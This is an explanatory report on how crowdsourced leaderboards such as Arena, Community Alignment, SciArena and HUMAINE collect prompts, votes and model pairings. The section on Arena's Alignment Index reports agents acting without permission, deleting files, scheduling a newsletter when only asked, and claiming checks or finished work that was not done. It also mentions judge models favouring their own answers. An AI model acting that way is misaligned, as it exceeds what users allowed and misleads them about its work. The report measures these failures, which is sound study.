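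Downloads show how hard it can be to interpret behaviour. Users downloaded more than 50,000 files in that week, and Arena's changelog listed downloads among the behaviour Arena measured, although they were not one of the five signals in the ranking. A download might mean that the user liked the result, but some downloads follow a failure, because Arena tells users how to download their files when a session has become unusable. Users who connect their own code repository receive the finished work there, so they have nothing to download even if they like the result.

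The choice of signals can also change which model comes first. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) 107 points ahead of the next model. On Task Completion alone, the signal closest to a vote, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was first, eight points ahead of Fable in second. These scores look like the Bradley–Terry scores on Arena's other leaderboards, but they don't come from battles, so a 107-point lead doesn't correspond to a win rate.

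### How two signals miscounted

On 30 September 2026, Arena changed its definition of steerability because the old one measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Under the old definition, an agent that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed nine of them when corrected would score 90%, while an agent that made two mistakes in 100 turns and fixed one would score 50%. Most people would prefer the second agent, because they would have to correct it twice instead of ten times. The new definition covers every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent gets credit for getting something right the first time, and repeated corrections lower its score more than a single one.

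The bash signal had the same fault. It measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent got no credit for sessions without errors. Comparing only sessions with errors also undermined the random assignment. The sessions in which a strong agent makes errors may be unusually hard, while a weak agent makes errors in easy sessions too, so the comparison is unfair to the strong agent.

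Arena's rules for detecting errors were also unreliable. They counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors that occurred inside a chain of commands. They also treated any later command that worked as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem. On 12 October, Arena replaced the rules with a language model that judges each command's purpose and result, and began counting failures per command. Many models changed position, so differences between scores from before and after that date would partly reflect the new definitions rather than changes in the agents' work.

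### Failures that users don't notice

Users' behaviour can only reflect what they know, so someone may thank an agent for finishing a job without realising that it skipped part of the work. On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to measure three kinds of failure: acting without permission, attributing a decision to the user that the user never made, and presenting unfinished work as complete. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena (2026) reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they hadn't.

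At first, the index relied on users' objections to detect failures. On 17 November, Arena began having language models from several companies read each sampled session in full, and it now records a failure when most of them agree that one occurred. In one of Arena's examples, reproduced by Releasebot, a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet, and the agent schedules it and replies that it is scheduled now. The user may be happy with this, but they had only asked a question. Measured failure rates generally rose under the new method, partly because Arena also clarified what counts as a failure, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

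This is a sensible way to find hidden failures, but it measures whether an agent followed Arena's principles, as judged by other models, and no longer measures what users prefer. The judging models also have biases. Arena found in September that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Using several companies' models reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but not the effect of errors they all share.

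### Consent and interruption

Collecting votes during real work involves recording some of that work. To produce suggestions, Copilot Arena had to send the user's current file to its servers and to the companies that run the models. By default it also kept the code for research. If users turned this off, the extension still recorded their votes and details such as the file type and the length of each suggestion. Chi and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board and published only a small set of examples that they had checked by hand. Programmers whose employers forbid sharing code still could not use the tool without breaking that rule, so its data probably underrepresents confidential commercial work. Inclusion Arena's design includes steps to remove personal details and enforce explicit consent.

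Users who agree to share data may not know which of their actions count as judgments. A Copilot Arena user saw the models' names after each choice and could look back at past votes. In Agent Mode, a remark such as "this is broken" can lower a model's score even if the user never voted. People may react more naturally when they aren't thinking about a leaderboard, but they have less control over how their reactions are interpreted. In direct chat, battles let visitors see that Arena is asking for a choice, but they interrupt someone who had asked for one particular model. If people in a hurry skip more often, the votes will come disproportionately from those with more time.

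Other people's information can enter the record too. Since October 2026, Agent Mode users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and their calendars. A session can include messages from colleagues or customers who have never visited Arena, and the user's consent does not cover them.

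## Which prompts and answers does the data cover?

Even well-chosen voters can judge only the prompts and answers that are collected. If nobody asks about pensions, the votes contain no evidence about which model explains pensions best. Voters also can't show that they wanted a different answer when every model gives nearly the same one.

### Three sources of prompts

Participants can write any prompt they like, as on Arena. These prompts mostly come from real needs, and the voter knows what the prompt was meant to ask. Someone who pastes in a broken program and types "fix this" knows which fault matters, while another judge would have to guess. But visitors seldom ask exactly the same question, so usually only one person judges each pair of answers. If a Brazilian voter prefers the warmer answer to a question about divorce and a French voter prefers the drier answer to a question about tax,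 an analyst can't tell whether the difference comes from the voters or the questions. Rare subjects also get few votes, and people may avoid asking about illness or debt on a site that publishes conversations. Prompts from software in use are also realistic, but they cover only the tasks that the software does.

Researchers who set the prompts in advance can show the same prompt to many people and include a rare subject as often as they need. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) set prompts in advance for part of Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can see when, for instance, six people chose one answer and four chose another. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge differently when the question isn't their own.

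A preset list also covers only the subjects its writers allow. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft their list and told it to avoid several subjects, including health, politics, misinformation and human rights. People's values probably differ more on these subjects than on travel plans, so the list, which is the best part of the data for comparing people, leaves out many likely disagreements.

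The third option is to steer participants towards a kind of subject and let them write the prompt. Community Alignment did this too, after giving its annotators preset prompts. Its instructions, which reused wording from PRISM, asked annotators to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics. Steering gets participants to write, in their own words, about subjects they would rarely raise in an open text box. But the researchers then decide how common those subjects are, so the data can't show how often people ask a chatbot about religion. Some participants will also invent a question just to satisfy the instruction.

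### What 600 topics show

LMSYS used software to sort its early prompts by subject. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings. A second program compressed each list to five numbers, and a third looked for dense groups of at least 32 prompts. LMSYS then gave GPT-4 Turbo ten prompts from each group and asked it to name the topic. This produced 600 topics, including poetry, programming and medical questions. The largest held about 1% of the prompts, and most of the others held less than 0.5%.

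These figures show that the dataset doesn't just repeat the same few questions, but the number of topics depends partly on the method's settings. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to 200,000 Arena prompts and found 4,000 topics. Many small topics can also belong to one large subject. Python games, database queries and multi-threading in C++ each made up only 0.2% or 0.3% of the early prompts, but coding as a whole made up 26% of the prompts that LMArena analysed in mid-2025.

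A varied set of prompts may still not match what a population needs, because it can cover the right subjects in the wrong proportions. A dataset could include every subject that a hospital's nurses ask about and still have fifty programming prompts for each one about medication. Caoui's figures suggest an imbalance of this kind, with the share of maths and coding roughly two to four times as large on Arena as on ChatGPT. LMSYS itself warned that prompts from a chat website might not reflect specialist fields or the use of models inside products. LMArena (2025) later said it believed an open site would attract people who accurately reflect the wider group of users, but gave no measurements to support this.

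### How the topic mix changes the result

The proportions matter because a model's lead can vary greatly from one topic to another. LMSYS's comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat gave these results by topic:

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Python game programming | 96.7% |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| Database queries in SQL | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
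| Linguistic analysis and wordplay | 58.3% |
| Travel itineraries | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |

With 30 prompts per topic, the margin of error on the last figure is about 18 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable.

As with groups of voters, the overall win rate is an average weighted by each topic's share of the prompts. GPT-4's average win rate is 80.4% on the four programming topics and 59.2% on the other four. If programming supplies 80% of the prompts, GPT-4 wins 76% overall and leads by about 200 rating points. With the same models and the same judgments of their answers, cutting programming to 20% of the prompts lowers GPT-4's win rate to 63% and roughly halves its lead, to about 95 points.

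GPT-4 stays ahead under any mix of these topics, but for other pairs of models, the mix can determine which one ranks higher. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) compared Llama 3 70B with five of the top-ranked models. Voters preferred Llama 3 on open-ended writing and creative tasks, and the other models on maths and coding. If a model wins 60% of writing battles and 40% of coding battles, it comes out ahead overall only when more than half of the prompts are writing prompts.

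### Removing repeated prompts

Collectors can partly correct an unwanted mix of prompts after voting, most simply by removing repeats. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked for repeats in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counted two prompts as duplicates if their embedding similarity was at least 0.7, a threshold that staff chose by reading examples. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. Fewer than 1% appeared in widely used benchmarks.

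Many of the repeats were greetings, and 2.1% of all the prompts were some version of "hi". Others came from people who put the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. Removing these raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Visitors also liked trick questions that many models got wrong, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". These questions surged when new models were released, including in the week of 8 August 2024, after an update to GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found a jump in "both are bad" votes in the same week, which the surge may partly explain.

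Arena removes some copies of only the most frequent prompts, and LMArena's 2025 policy gives the top 0.1% as an example. This stops a greeting from counting thousands of times and gives developers less to gain from training on questions that are sure to come back. The effect on scores can be small. LMSYS found that removing duplicates did not significantly change Llama 3's win rate.

Thinning out repeated prompts also discards information about how many people need each kind of help. If thousands of people ask how to word a resignation letter, a model that does this well is useful to all of them. Removing most of those prompts makes the data more varied but less representative of actual use.

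### Separate rankings for separate needs

A category leaderboard uses only the votes on one kind of prompt. This lets readers choose the ranking closest to their own needs, but someone has to decide which prompts belong in it. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, announced a ranking for more demanding requests. It scores each prompt by how many of seven criteria it meets:

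- it asks for something specific
- it needs knowledge of a field
- it has several parts or levels
- it requires problem-solving
- it calls for creativity
- it demands technical accuracy
- it has a real-world use

A prompt that meets at least six counts as hard. According to Arena, about 20% of prompts qualified in May 2024.

A language model labels the prompts, so switching to a new labeller can change the measured mix of prompts even if people are asking the same things. In mid-2025, LMArena reported a rise in hard prompts and a sharp fall in "instruction following" prompts, but it had also switched labellers. In a test against labels agreed by larger models, the old labeller put about 1.6 prompts in the instruction-following category for every one that belonged there, and the new one put in about 0.8. The switch alone would therefore have roughly halved the category, and LMArena attributes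 most of the fall to it. The same calculation suggests that the switch raised the measured share of hard prompts by about a fifth, so it probably explains part of that increase too.

Harder prompts can separate models that otherwise look equal. Arena Expert, which opened in November 2025, ranks models on the hardest prompts from expert users. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which used data from 1 December 2025, Grok 4.1 was five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in the general ranking. On expert prompts, Claude was 105 points ahead, enough to win about 65% of battles against Grok. LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the expert ranking uses different prompts as well as different voters, and either could have widened the gap.

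Arena's 2026 leaderboards also include occupational filters, which rank models on prompts associated with particular kinds of work. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Showdown, Scale AI's comparison platform. It found that people in science and engineering mainly used models to solve problems, while legal professionals used them heavily for drafting. Preferences between models also differed by profession. A law firm would therefore learn more from a legal ranking than from a general one, if the legal ranking has enough votes.

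### Arena-Hard: 500 prompts from 200,000

Developers often want results faster than a public site can provide them. Li and colleagues therefore built Arena-Hard-Auto, a fixed test made from prompts that Arena's visitors had written. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text. They sorted the rest into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on the seven criteria. They discarded prompts that met fewer than six criteria and topics whose average score was below five, which left just over 500 topics. They then drew 250 topics at random and took two prompts from each.

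An AI model also judges the answers in Arena-Hard-Auto, so the test involves no new human votes. Testing one model costs about $20. The test could separate 87% of the pairs among 20 leading models with confidence, compared with 23% for MT-Bench, an older set of conversation questions. This is mainly because hard prompts widen the gaps between models. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat often did about equally well on easy requests, but GPT-4's win rate rose steadily with the prompt's score.

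The selection greatly reduces coverage. It removed about seven in eight topics, including one on flirtatious text messages, because their prompts were too simple or vague. The remaining prompts are mostly about technical problem-solving. Taking two prompts from every chosen topic also gives a rare topic the same weight as a popular one. A developer can use the test to find out whether a new version of a model solves harder problems, but not whether ordinary users will like it better.

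Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model ranking from 250 selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena's English ranking, compared with only 0.46 for 250 random prompts. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that their selection works. However, the random prompts still separated 76% of the model pairs with confidence, so their ranking was not mostly noise. It may have differed from Arena's partly because ordinary ChatGPT users ask for different things than Arena's visitors do.

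### Search Arena and SciArena

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, describe a separate tab they added to Chatbot Arena in March 2025, where every model could search the web. In seven weeks it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. English made up 58% of the prompts, Russian 12% and Chinese 7%. Users could write anything, but the researchers note that the search setting itself encouraged questions that needed a search.

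Search Arena's prompts were quite unlike the ones experts had written to test the same kind of model. They averaged 57 words, compared with 16 for the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test and 103 for BrowseComp's puzzles, which are full of conditions. Only 19% of Search Arena's prompts simply asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations or a summary of several sources, so a developer who relied on the factual tests would have missed most of what these visitors wanted.

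Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether results carry over between settings. In Search Arena, a model without web search did worse than models with it. In the general text arena, a model with web search did about as well overall as one without, and better on factual questions. The general ranking alone would therefore have given readers little sign of how much search matters to people who need current information.

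*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also selected its first voters, 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and then opened the site to the public. A user asks a question about scientific literature, and the system retrieves up to 30 relevant passages from papers. Two models write answers from the same passages, so voters compare how well the models use the evidence rather than how well they find it. By 11 January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes on 47 models. A third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, a quarter asked about the state of the art, and nearly a quarter asked about challenges and limitations. Fewer than 5% asked the models to find papers.

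SciArena also ranks models within four broad disciplines, but dividing the votes this way leaves few for each score. GPT-5.1 scored 1,161 in natural science and 996 in the humanities and social sciences, but it had taken part in only 200 battles in total. If these were spread evenly, each score would be based on about 50 battles and have a margin of error of around 100 points. Most such differences are too uncertain to guide a choice of model. Sites with a narrower scope, such as BiomedArena, a biomedical platform that Arena supports, will need to recruit many specialists to avoid the same problem.

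### Why a vote can't reveal a missing answer

Even a perfect set of prompts can leave preferences unmeasured if the answers are too similar. Suppose people in two towns ask a chatbot for comfort after a death. Answer A is short and secular, answer B is long and secular, and answer C draws on religious faith. Everyone in the first town prefers C to A and A to B. Everyone in the second prefers A to B and B to C. If the data compares only A and B, both towns will appear to have the same preferences, and their disagreement about C will go unmeasured.

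Suppose two towns both prefer answer A to answer B, but one would like a third answer, C, best and the other would like it least. If the collector shows only A and B, both towns vote for A every time and their records are identical. More votes on A and B would not help, because no statistical model can recover the difference from those votes alone. A "both are bad" button would let people record that they were dissatisfied, but not what they wanted instead.

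This may not matter to someone choosing between two existing models, since C isn't available. It matters much more to a developer who wants to learn what people would like a model to do, or to a researcher who wants to know whether two groups disagree.

### Do models' answers vary less than people's preferences?

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had picked the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one struck a balance between them.

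Most of the sets varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual freedom. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and an AI judge placed those answers on the same scales.

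People's scores were spread widely around the balanced point in every country, but in English nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Fifty-nine percent of people scored below every model on at least one of the two scales. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

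The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. Each person's scores came from about 14 prompts, split between the two scales. Even people who picked answers at random would have differed from one another, and their scores would have centred on the balanced point. The models' scores were averaged over more prompts, so they varied less by chance. But noise in people's choices can't explain why the models' answers all leaned the same way.

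When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from a model, at least one was a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one was a survival answer 30% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on people's scores. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can still express the same values.

### Asking for different answers

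Zhang and colleagues address this by having one model write all the candidate answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". Once the model has written a secular answer, it is less likely to write another in the same set. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of answer.

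They then checked whether a model could learn more from the new sets. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values. When the judge chose among four ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, training on its choices had almost no effect. In one test, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 50% of comparisons with the original model. PRISM's own answers, from 21 different models, raised this to 53%, while deliberately varied answers from Llama alone raised it to 82%. The ordinary sets gave the judge too little to choose between. Unreliable voters can't explain the difference, because the same judge made the choices and marked the results.

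The Community Alignment dataset uses this method. The YouGov panel took part only in the survey. For the dataset, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the same five countries during 2025, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They made 233,319 choices, each among four answers, and explained 44% of them in writing. Two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B generated every answer. For the first message in a conversation, it generated three varied answers and one default answer. After that, all four were varied.

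Recruitment fell short of its targets. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers added a second round of recruitment and identified a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. All the instructions were in English, so people in Brazil could judge answers in Portuguese only if they also knew some English. This requirement excludes many of the people whose preferences are hardest to learn about.

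Deliberate variety also changes what the votes mean. Because one model wrote every answer, the dataset can't rank models. A traditional answer that wins 30% of the choices in these sets might rarely appear in normal use, so the 30% measures how many people would choose it if offered it. An answer written to be different may also be less well written, and some people may reject it for that reason rather than for its values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the training benefit only on these two scales. Preferences about humour, bluntness or how much to explain might need other instructions, and researchers have to suspect that a preference exists before they can ask for answers that would reveal it. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, participants could describe the answer they wanted when none of the choices suited them. This takes more effort than voting, but it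 can reveal an answer the researchers had not thought of.

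## Which models should be compared with each other?

Visitors to a public site usually write the prompt, but the site decides which two models answer it. The simplest rule is to show every pair equally often. This treats all models alike and makes the votes easy to analyse, but many votes are spent on pairs with a predictable winner. Collectors can learn more from the same number of votes by showing some pairs more often than others, although the ranking may then depend on which pairs people saw.

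### Votes that add little

If model A wins 99 of every 100 battles against model B, one more win for A adds little information about the gap between their scores. Fisher information measures how much a vote adds on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted win rate, so it is largest when the two models are equally likely to win.

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate | Information per vote, compared with an even match |
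|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 64% | 92% |
| 200 | 76% | 73% |
| 400 | 91% | 33% |
| 800 | 99% | 4% |

It takes about three votes on models 400 points apart to learn as much as one vote on equal models reveals.

Showing every pair of models equally often also wastes votes when the aim is to estimate win rates rather than scores. After 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a pair with a 50% win rate and about 6 for a pair with a 91% win rate. The second pair needs fewer votes to reach the same precision but receives as many as the first.

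Matching only near-equals would go too far, at least for an overall ranking. Take two models 800 points apart, with others spaced evenly between them, and 1,000 votes to measure the gap. The collector can match the two directly or add up smaller gaps through the models in between. If there are *k* steps and *N* votes, each step gets *N*/*k* votes, and the errors of the steps add up:

$$\text{variance of the total gap} = k \times \frac{1}{(N/k)\,p(1-p)} = \frac{k^2}{N\,p(1-p)}$$

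| Steps | Gap at each step | Margin of error on the 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 109 points |
| 2 | 400 | 75 points |
| 4 | 200 | 101 points |
| 8 | 100 | 179 points |

Comparing the two models directly wastes votes because the stronger one almost always wins, while linking them through eight small steps accumulates too much error. Two fairly large steps work best. This calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, so that the gaps between models can be added.

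### LMSYS's rule for choosing the next pair

Active sampling replaces the equal split with a rule that favours the pairs where another vote should reduce uncertainty most. LMSYS proposed this version for Chatbot Arena:

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here *a* is a pair of models, *t* is the number of the battle, and *P<sub>t</sub>*(*a*) is the chance that the pair appears in battle *t*. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The site calculates the right-hand side for every pair, then scales the results so that the chances add up to 1. The number of times the pair has already appeared is *n<sub>a</sub>*, and Σ̂<sub>*t*,*a*,*a*</sub> is the current estimate of the variance of the pair's results. This estimate comes from a table with a row and a column for every pair, and the repeated *a* refers to the entry in the pair's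 own row and column.

The first square root represents the width of the confidence interval for the pair's win rate now, and the second represents the width after one more vote. The difference is therefore the expected benefit of showing the pair again. Once a pair has more than a few votes, this is close to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}}{2\,n_a^{3/2}}$$

Suppose two pairs of models have the same variance, but people have seen one pair 100 times and the other 400 times. The rule then shows the first pair about eight times as often, because 4 to the power 3/2 is 8. If people have seen both pairs equally often, the rule more often shows the pair whose results vary more.

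LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation. It fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, then used those scores to generate artificial votes, choosing pairs either with the rule or at random.

| Goal | Votes with random pairs | Votes with active sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| Scores to a precision of 0.3 (about 52 rating points) | 17,200 | 16,400 |

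Active sampling reduced the number of votes needed to estimate win rates by 35%, but the number needed for scores by only 5%. The main reason is that a model's score is estimated from all its battles, whereas LMSYS's estimate of the win rate of A against C uses only battles between A and C, so it stays uncertain until that pair gets its own votes. If 50 models share 17,200 votes evenly, each pair gets only 14 votes, but each model takes part in 688. Few models are therefore badly measured, and choosing pairs better helps less. The sampling rule was also designed to shrink the intervals around win rates, and one designed for scores might save more votes.

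The artificial votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the simulation could not show what happens when real preferences break it.

### How the choice of pairs can change the ranking

If model A beats model B 70% of the time, B beats model C 70% of the time, and A and C split their battles evenly, no single set of scores fits all three win rates. The Bradley–Terry fit finds scores for which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The table gives these scores in rating points, with C set to zero.

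| Pairs that people see | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 94 | 47 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C only | 0 | 147 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C only | 294 | 147 | 0 |

When every pair of models meets equally often, A ranks first because it wins the most battles overall. If A and B never meet, the fit is based only on A being level with C and B usually beating C, so it puts B 147 points ahead of A, although A would beat B 70% of the time. If A and C never meet, the fit predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. More votes on the same pairs would not correct either error.

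The ranking can change even when every pair of models is compared. In this example, B overtakes A when A–B battles are less than half as common as each of the other two pairings.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such inconsistency in real votes by giving each model two numbers, *u* and *v*, instead of a single score:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

If *v* is 1 for every model, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The values of *v* stayed close to 1 in votes from Inclusion Arena but varied more in public votes from Chatbot Arena, which suggests that a single score describes Chatbot Arena's votes less well. The two datasets covered different models, and the team used only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons, so the difference is weak evidence about rarely compared pairs. Still, it is a reason to take the three-model example seriously on a public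 site.

### Inverse-probability weighting

An analyst can correct for unequal sampling by counting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing its pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. To see why this works for win rates, let θ(*a*) be the true win rate of the first model in pair *a*. The analyst records 1/*P*(*a*) whenever that model wins a battle in the pair. Every other battle on the site counts as zero. The average then has the expected value

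$$P(a) \times \theta(a) \times \frac{1}{P(a)} = \theta(a)$$

The chance of showing the pair cancels out. For Bradley–Terry scores, LMSYS applies the same weight to each vote's part in the fit:

$$\hat{\xi} = \underset{\xi}{\arg\min} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\, \ell_t(\xi)$$

*A<sub>t</sub>* is the pair in battle *t*, *T* is the number of votes, and ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is a penalty that grows as the scores make vote *t* less likely. The fitted scores are those with the smallest total penalty. The weights are meant to produce the scores that equal sampling would give.

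Suppose the three-model example had 100 votes on A–B and 500 on each of the other pairs, with results that matched the true win rates. An unweighted fit would put B about 62 points ahead of A. Counting each A–B vote five times would restore the ranking produced by equal numbers of votes on each pair, with A 47 points ahead of B.

The correction works only if every pair has some chance of appearing. If A and B are never compared, there are no votes to weight. In LMSYS's notation, *P<sub>t</sub>*(*a*) must stay above a fixed minimum ε > 0. Active sampling can come close to breaking this condition by accident. If the first few votes on a pair all go one way, the pair's estimated variance may be zero, and the rule would then never show it again. A collector can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for every pair.

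Rare pairs also make the result noisier, because a few votes carry a lot of weight. If A and B meet only 10 times while the other pairs meet 500 times each, each A–B vote counts 50 times as much as a vote on another pair. A must win at least seven of the ten A–B battles to rank first. Even if the other two win rates are exactly right, B ranks first about 15% of the time and ties with A another 20%. With 100 A–B battles, B would rank first only about 1% of the time.

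This drawback appeared when Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025. The site had fewer votes on new models and could collect no more on retired ones, so it began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appeared. Confidence intervals widened and more models tied, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images. The method is part of *Arena-Rank*, the public code LMArena uses for its leaderboards, so anyone can apply it to the votes the company releases.

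This weighting cannot correct for pairs of models that have no chance of appearing, so Arena's policy is too strong when it states that the weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Arena cannot pair a retired model with one that arrives later, and it cannot pair two unreleased models because every battle must include a public one. It can still compare such models through shared opponents, but only by relying on the Bradley–Terry formula.

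Weighting pairs also doesn't correct for when people compared them. If a site shows a new model mostly in its first week, while visitors are trying trick questions, the extra votes reflect that week's prompts. The analyst would have to weight by date or type of prompt as well.

Choosing to weight all pairs equally on a long leaderboard makes the order of the top models depend mostly on how they did against much weaker ones. The ten leading models on Arena's text leaderboard form only 45 of its 90,951 possible pairs, so battles between those ten would carry 0.05% of the total weight if every pair had met and counted equally. Because the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation, a company choosing between the top two should also look at how they did against each other.

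### TrueSkill pairing in HUMAINE

HUMAINE compared 28 models, which make 378 possible pairs, but had only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons in each demographic group. An even split would have given each pair about five to seven comparisons per group. Petrova and colleagues instead chose pairs with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft Research designed to match players in online games.

TrueSkill gives each model an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. A win raises a model's μ and a loss lowers it, and an unexpected result moves it further. In its standard form, the system predicts a result with the formula

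$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal curve, and β describes how much performance varies between contests. For example, if β is 4, model *i* leads by 5 points and both uncertainties are 1, *i* has an 80% chance of winning. If *i* is new and its uncertainty is 8, the chance falls to 69%. Because uncertainty moves predictions towards 50%, a rule that favours unpredictable contests pairs a new model with a wide range of opponents, then narrows the range as the model's skill becomes clearer.

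The researchers ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 groups. Two models might be evenly matched among people over 55 but far apart among younger people, and separate tournaments let the algorithm allocate each group's votes based on how closely matched the models were in that group. The researchers then combined all the comparisons in their analysis.

Petrova and colleagues say that the algorithm maximises information and speeds up the ranking, but they report no comparison with random pairing, so the number of votes it saved is unknown. Their published statistical model has no inverse-probability weights. Choosing pairs on the basis of earlier results does not distort the scores if the statistical model describes people's choices correctly. Otherwise, the scores depend more on the pairs that the algorithm favoured. The leaderboard gives each language model's expected points in a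 tournament against all 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. This gives every opponent equal weight, but the points are calculated from the fitted statistical model, so any error in that model affects them.

### Placement matches and proximity sampling

Inclusion Arena, which collects votes inside two consumer apps, uses one method to introduce a new model and another to choose its later opponents. Both methods depend on an existing ranking, so Wang and colleagues paired roughly the first ten models at random.

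A new model then goes through "placement matches", a binary search through the existing ranking. It first plays a set number of battles against the middle model in the ranking. If it wins most of them, it next plays the middle model of the upper half. Otherwise, it plays the middle model of the lower half. The search ends when the new model's win rate against an opponent is close to 50% or fewer than three candidates remain. Its result against the last opponent determines its starting score.

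With 49 ranked models and 10 battles per round, a full search takes only five or six rounds, or at most about 60 battles. But a model that would beat the middle one 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of losing most of its ten battles and being placed in the wrong half. Later votes revise the score and can correct this mistake.

After placement, "proximity sampling" mostly matches models whose scores differ by less than a threshold *h*. To spread the battles fairly, it chooses the first model with a weight of

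$$w_i = 1 - \frac{n_i}{S}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the smallest number of battles that model *i* has had with any of its neighbours, and *S* is the number for the busiest pair on the platform. If *S* is 1,000, a model that has met one neighbour only 100 times gets a weight of 0.9, and a model that has met every neighbour at least 800 times gets 0.2 or less. The system then chooses an opponent from the first model's neighbours, favouring those it has met least. If too few models fall within the threshold, it uses the nearest ones instead.

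Wang and colleagues calculated the benefit for 100 imaginary models with scores spread over 1,000 points. Compared with random pairing, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the scores by 37% with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so random pairing would need about 59% more votes to match the first result and 46% more to match the second. These gains are much larger than the 5% that LMSYS found for scores. One likely reason is that models spread over 1,000 points produce many one-sided battles when paired at random, and a site with more closely matched models would benefit less.

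In a related simulation, the errors were smallest when the threshold *h* was about 150 points. A smaller threshold left too few links between distant parts of the ranking, while a larger one brought back battles with predictable outcomes. This is the same trade-off as in the chain of steps.

The team also tested proximity sampling on 1,093,875 human votes from Chatbot Arena, after removing ties. They used the first 20% to set initial scores, then went through the rest in date order and kept only the votes that proximity sampling would have chosen. With 66% of the votes, the scores typically differed from the full-dataset scores by 3.07 points. Keeping votes in Chatbot Arena's original proportions took 75% of them, about 14% more votes than proximity sampling, to reach a slightly lower error of 3.00 points.

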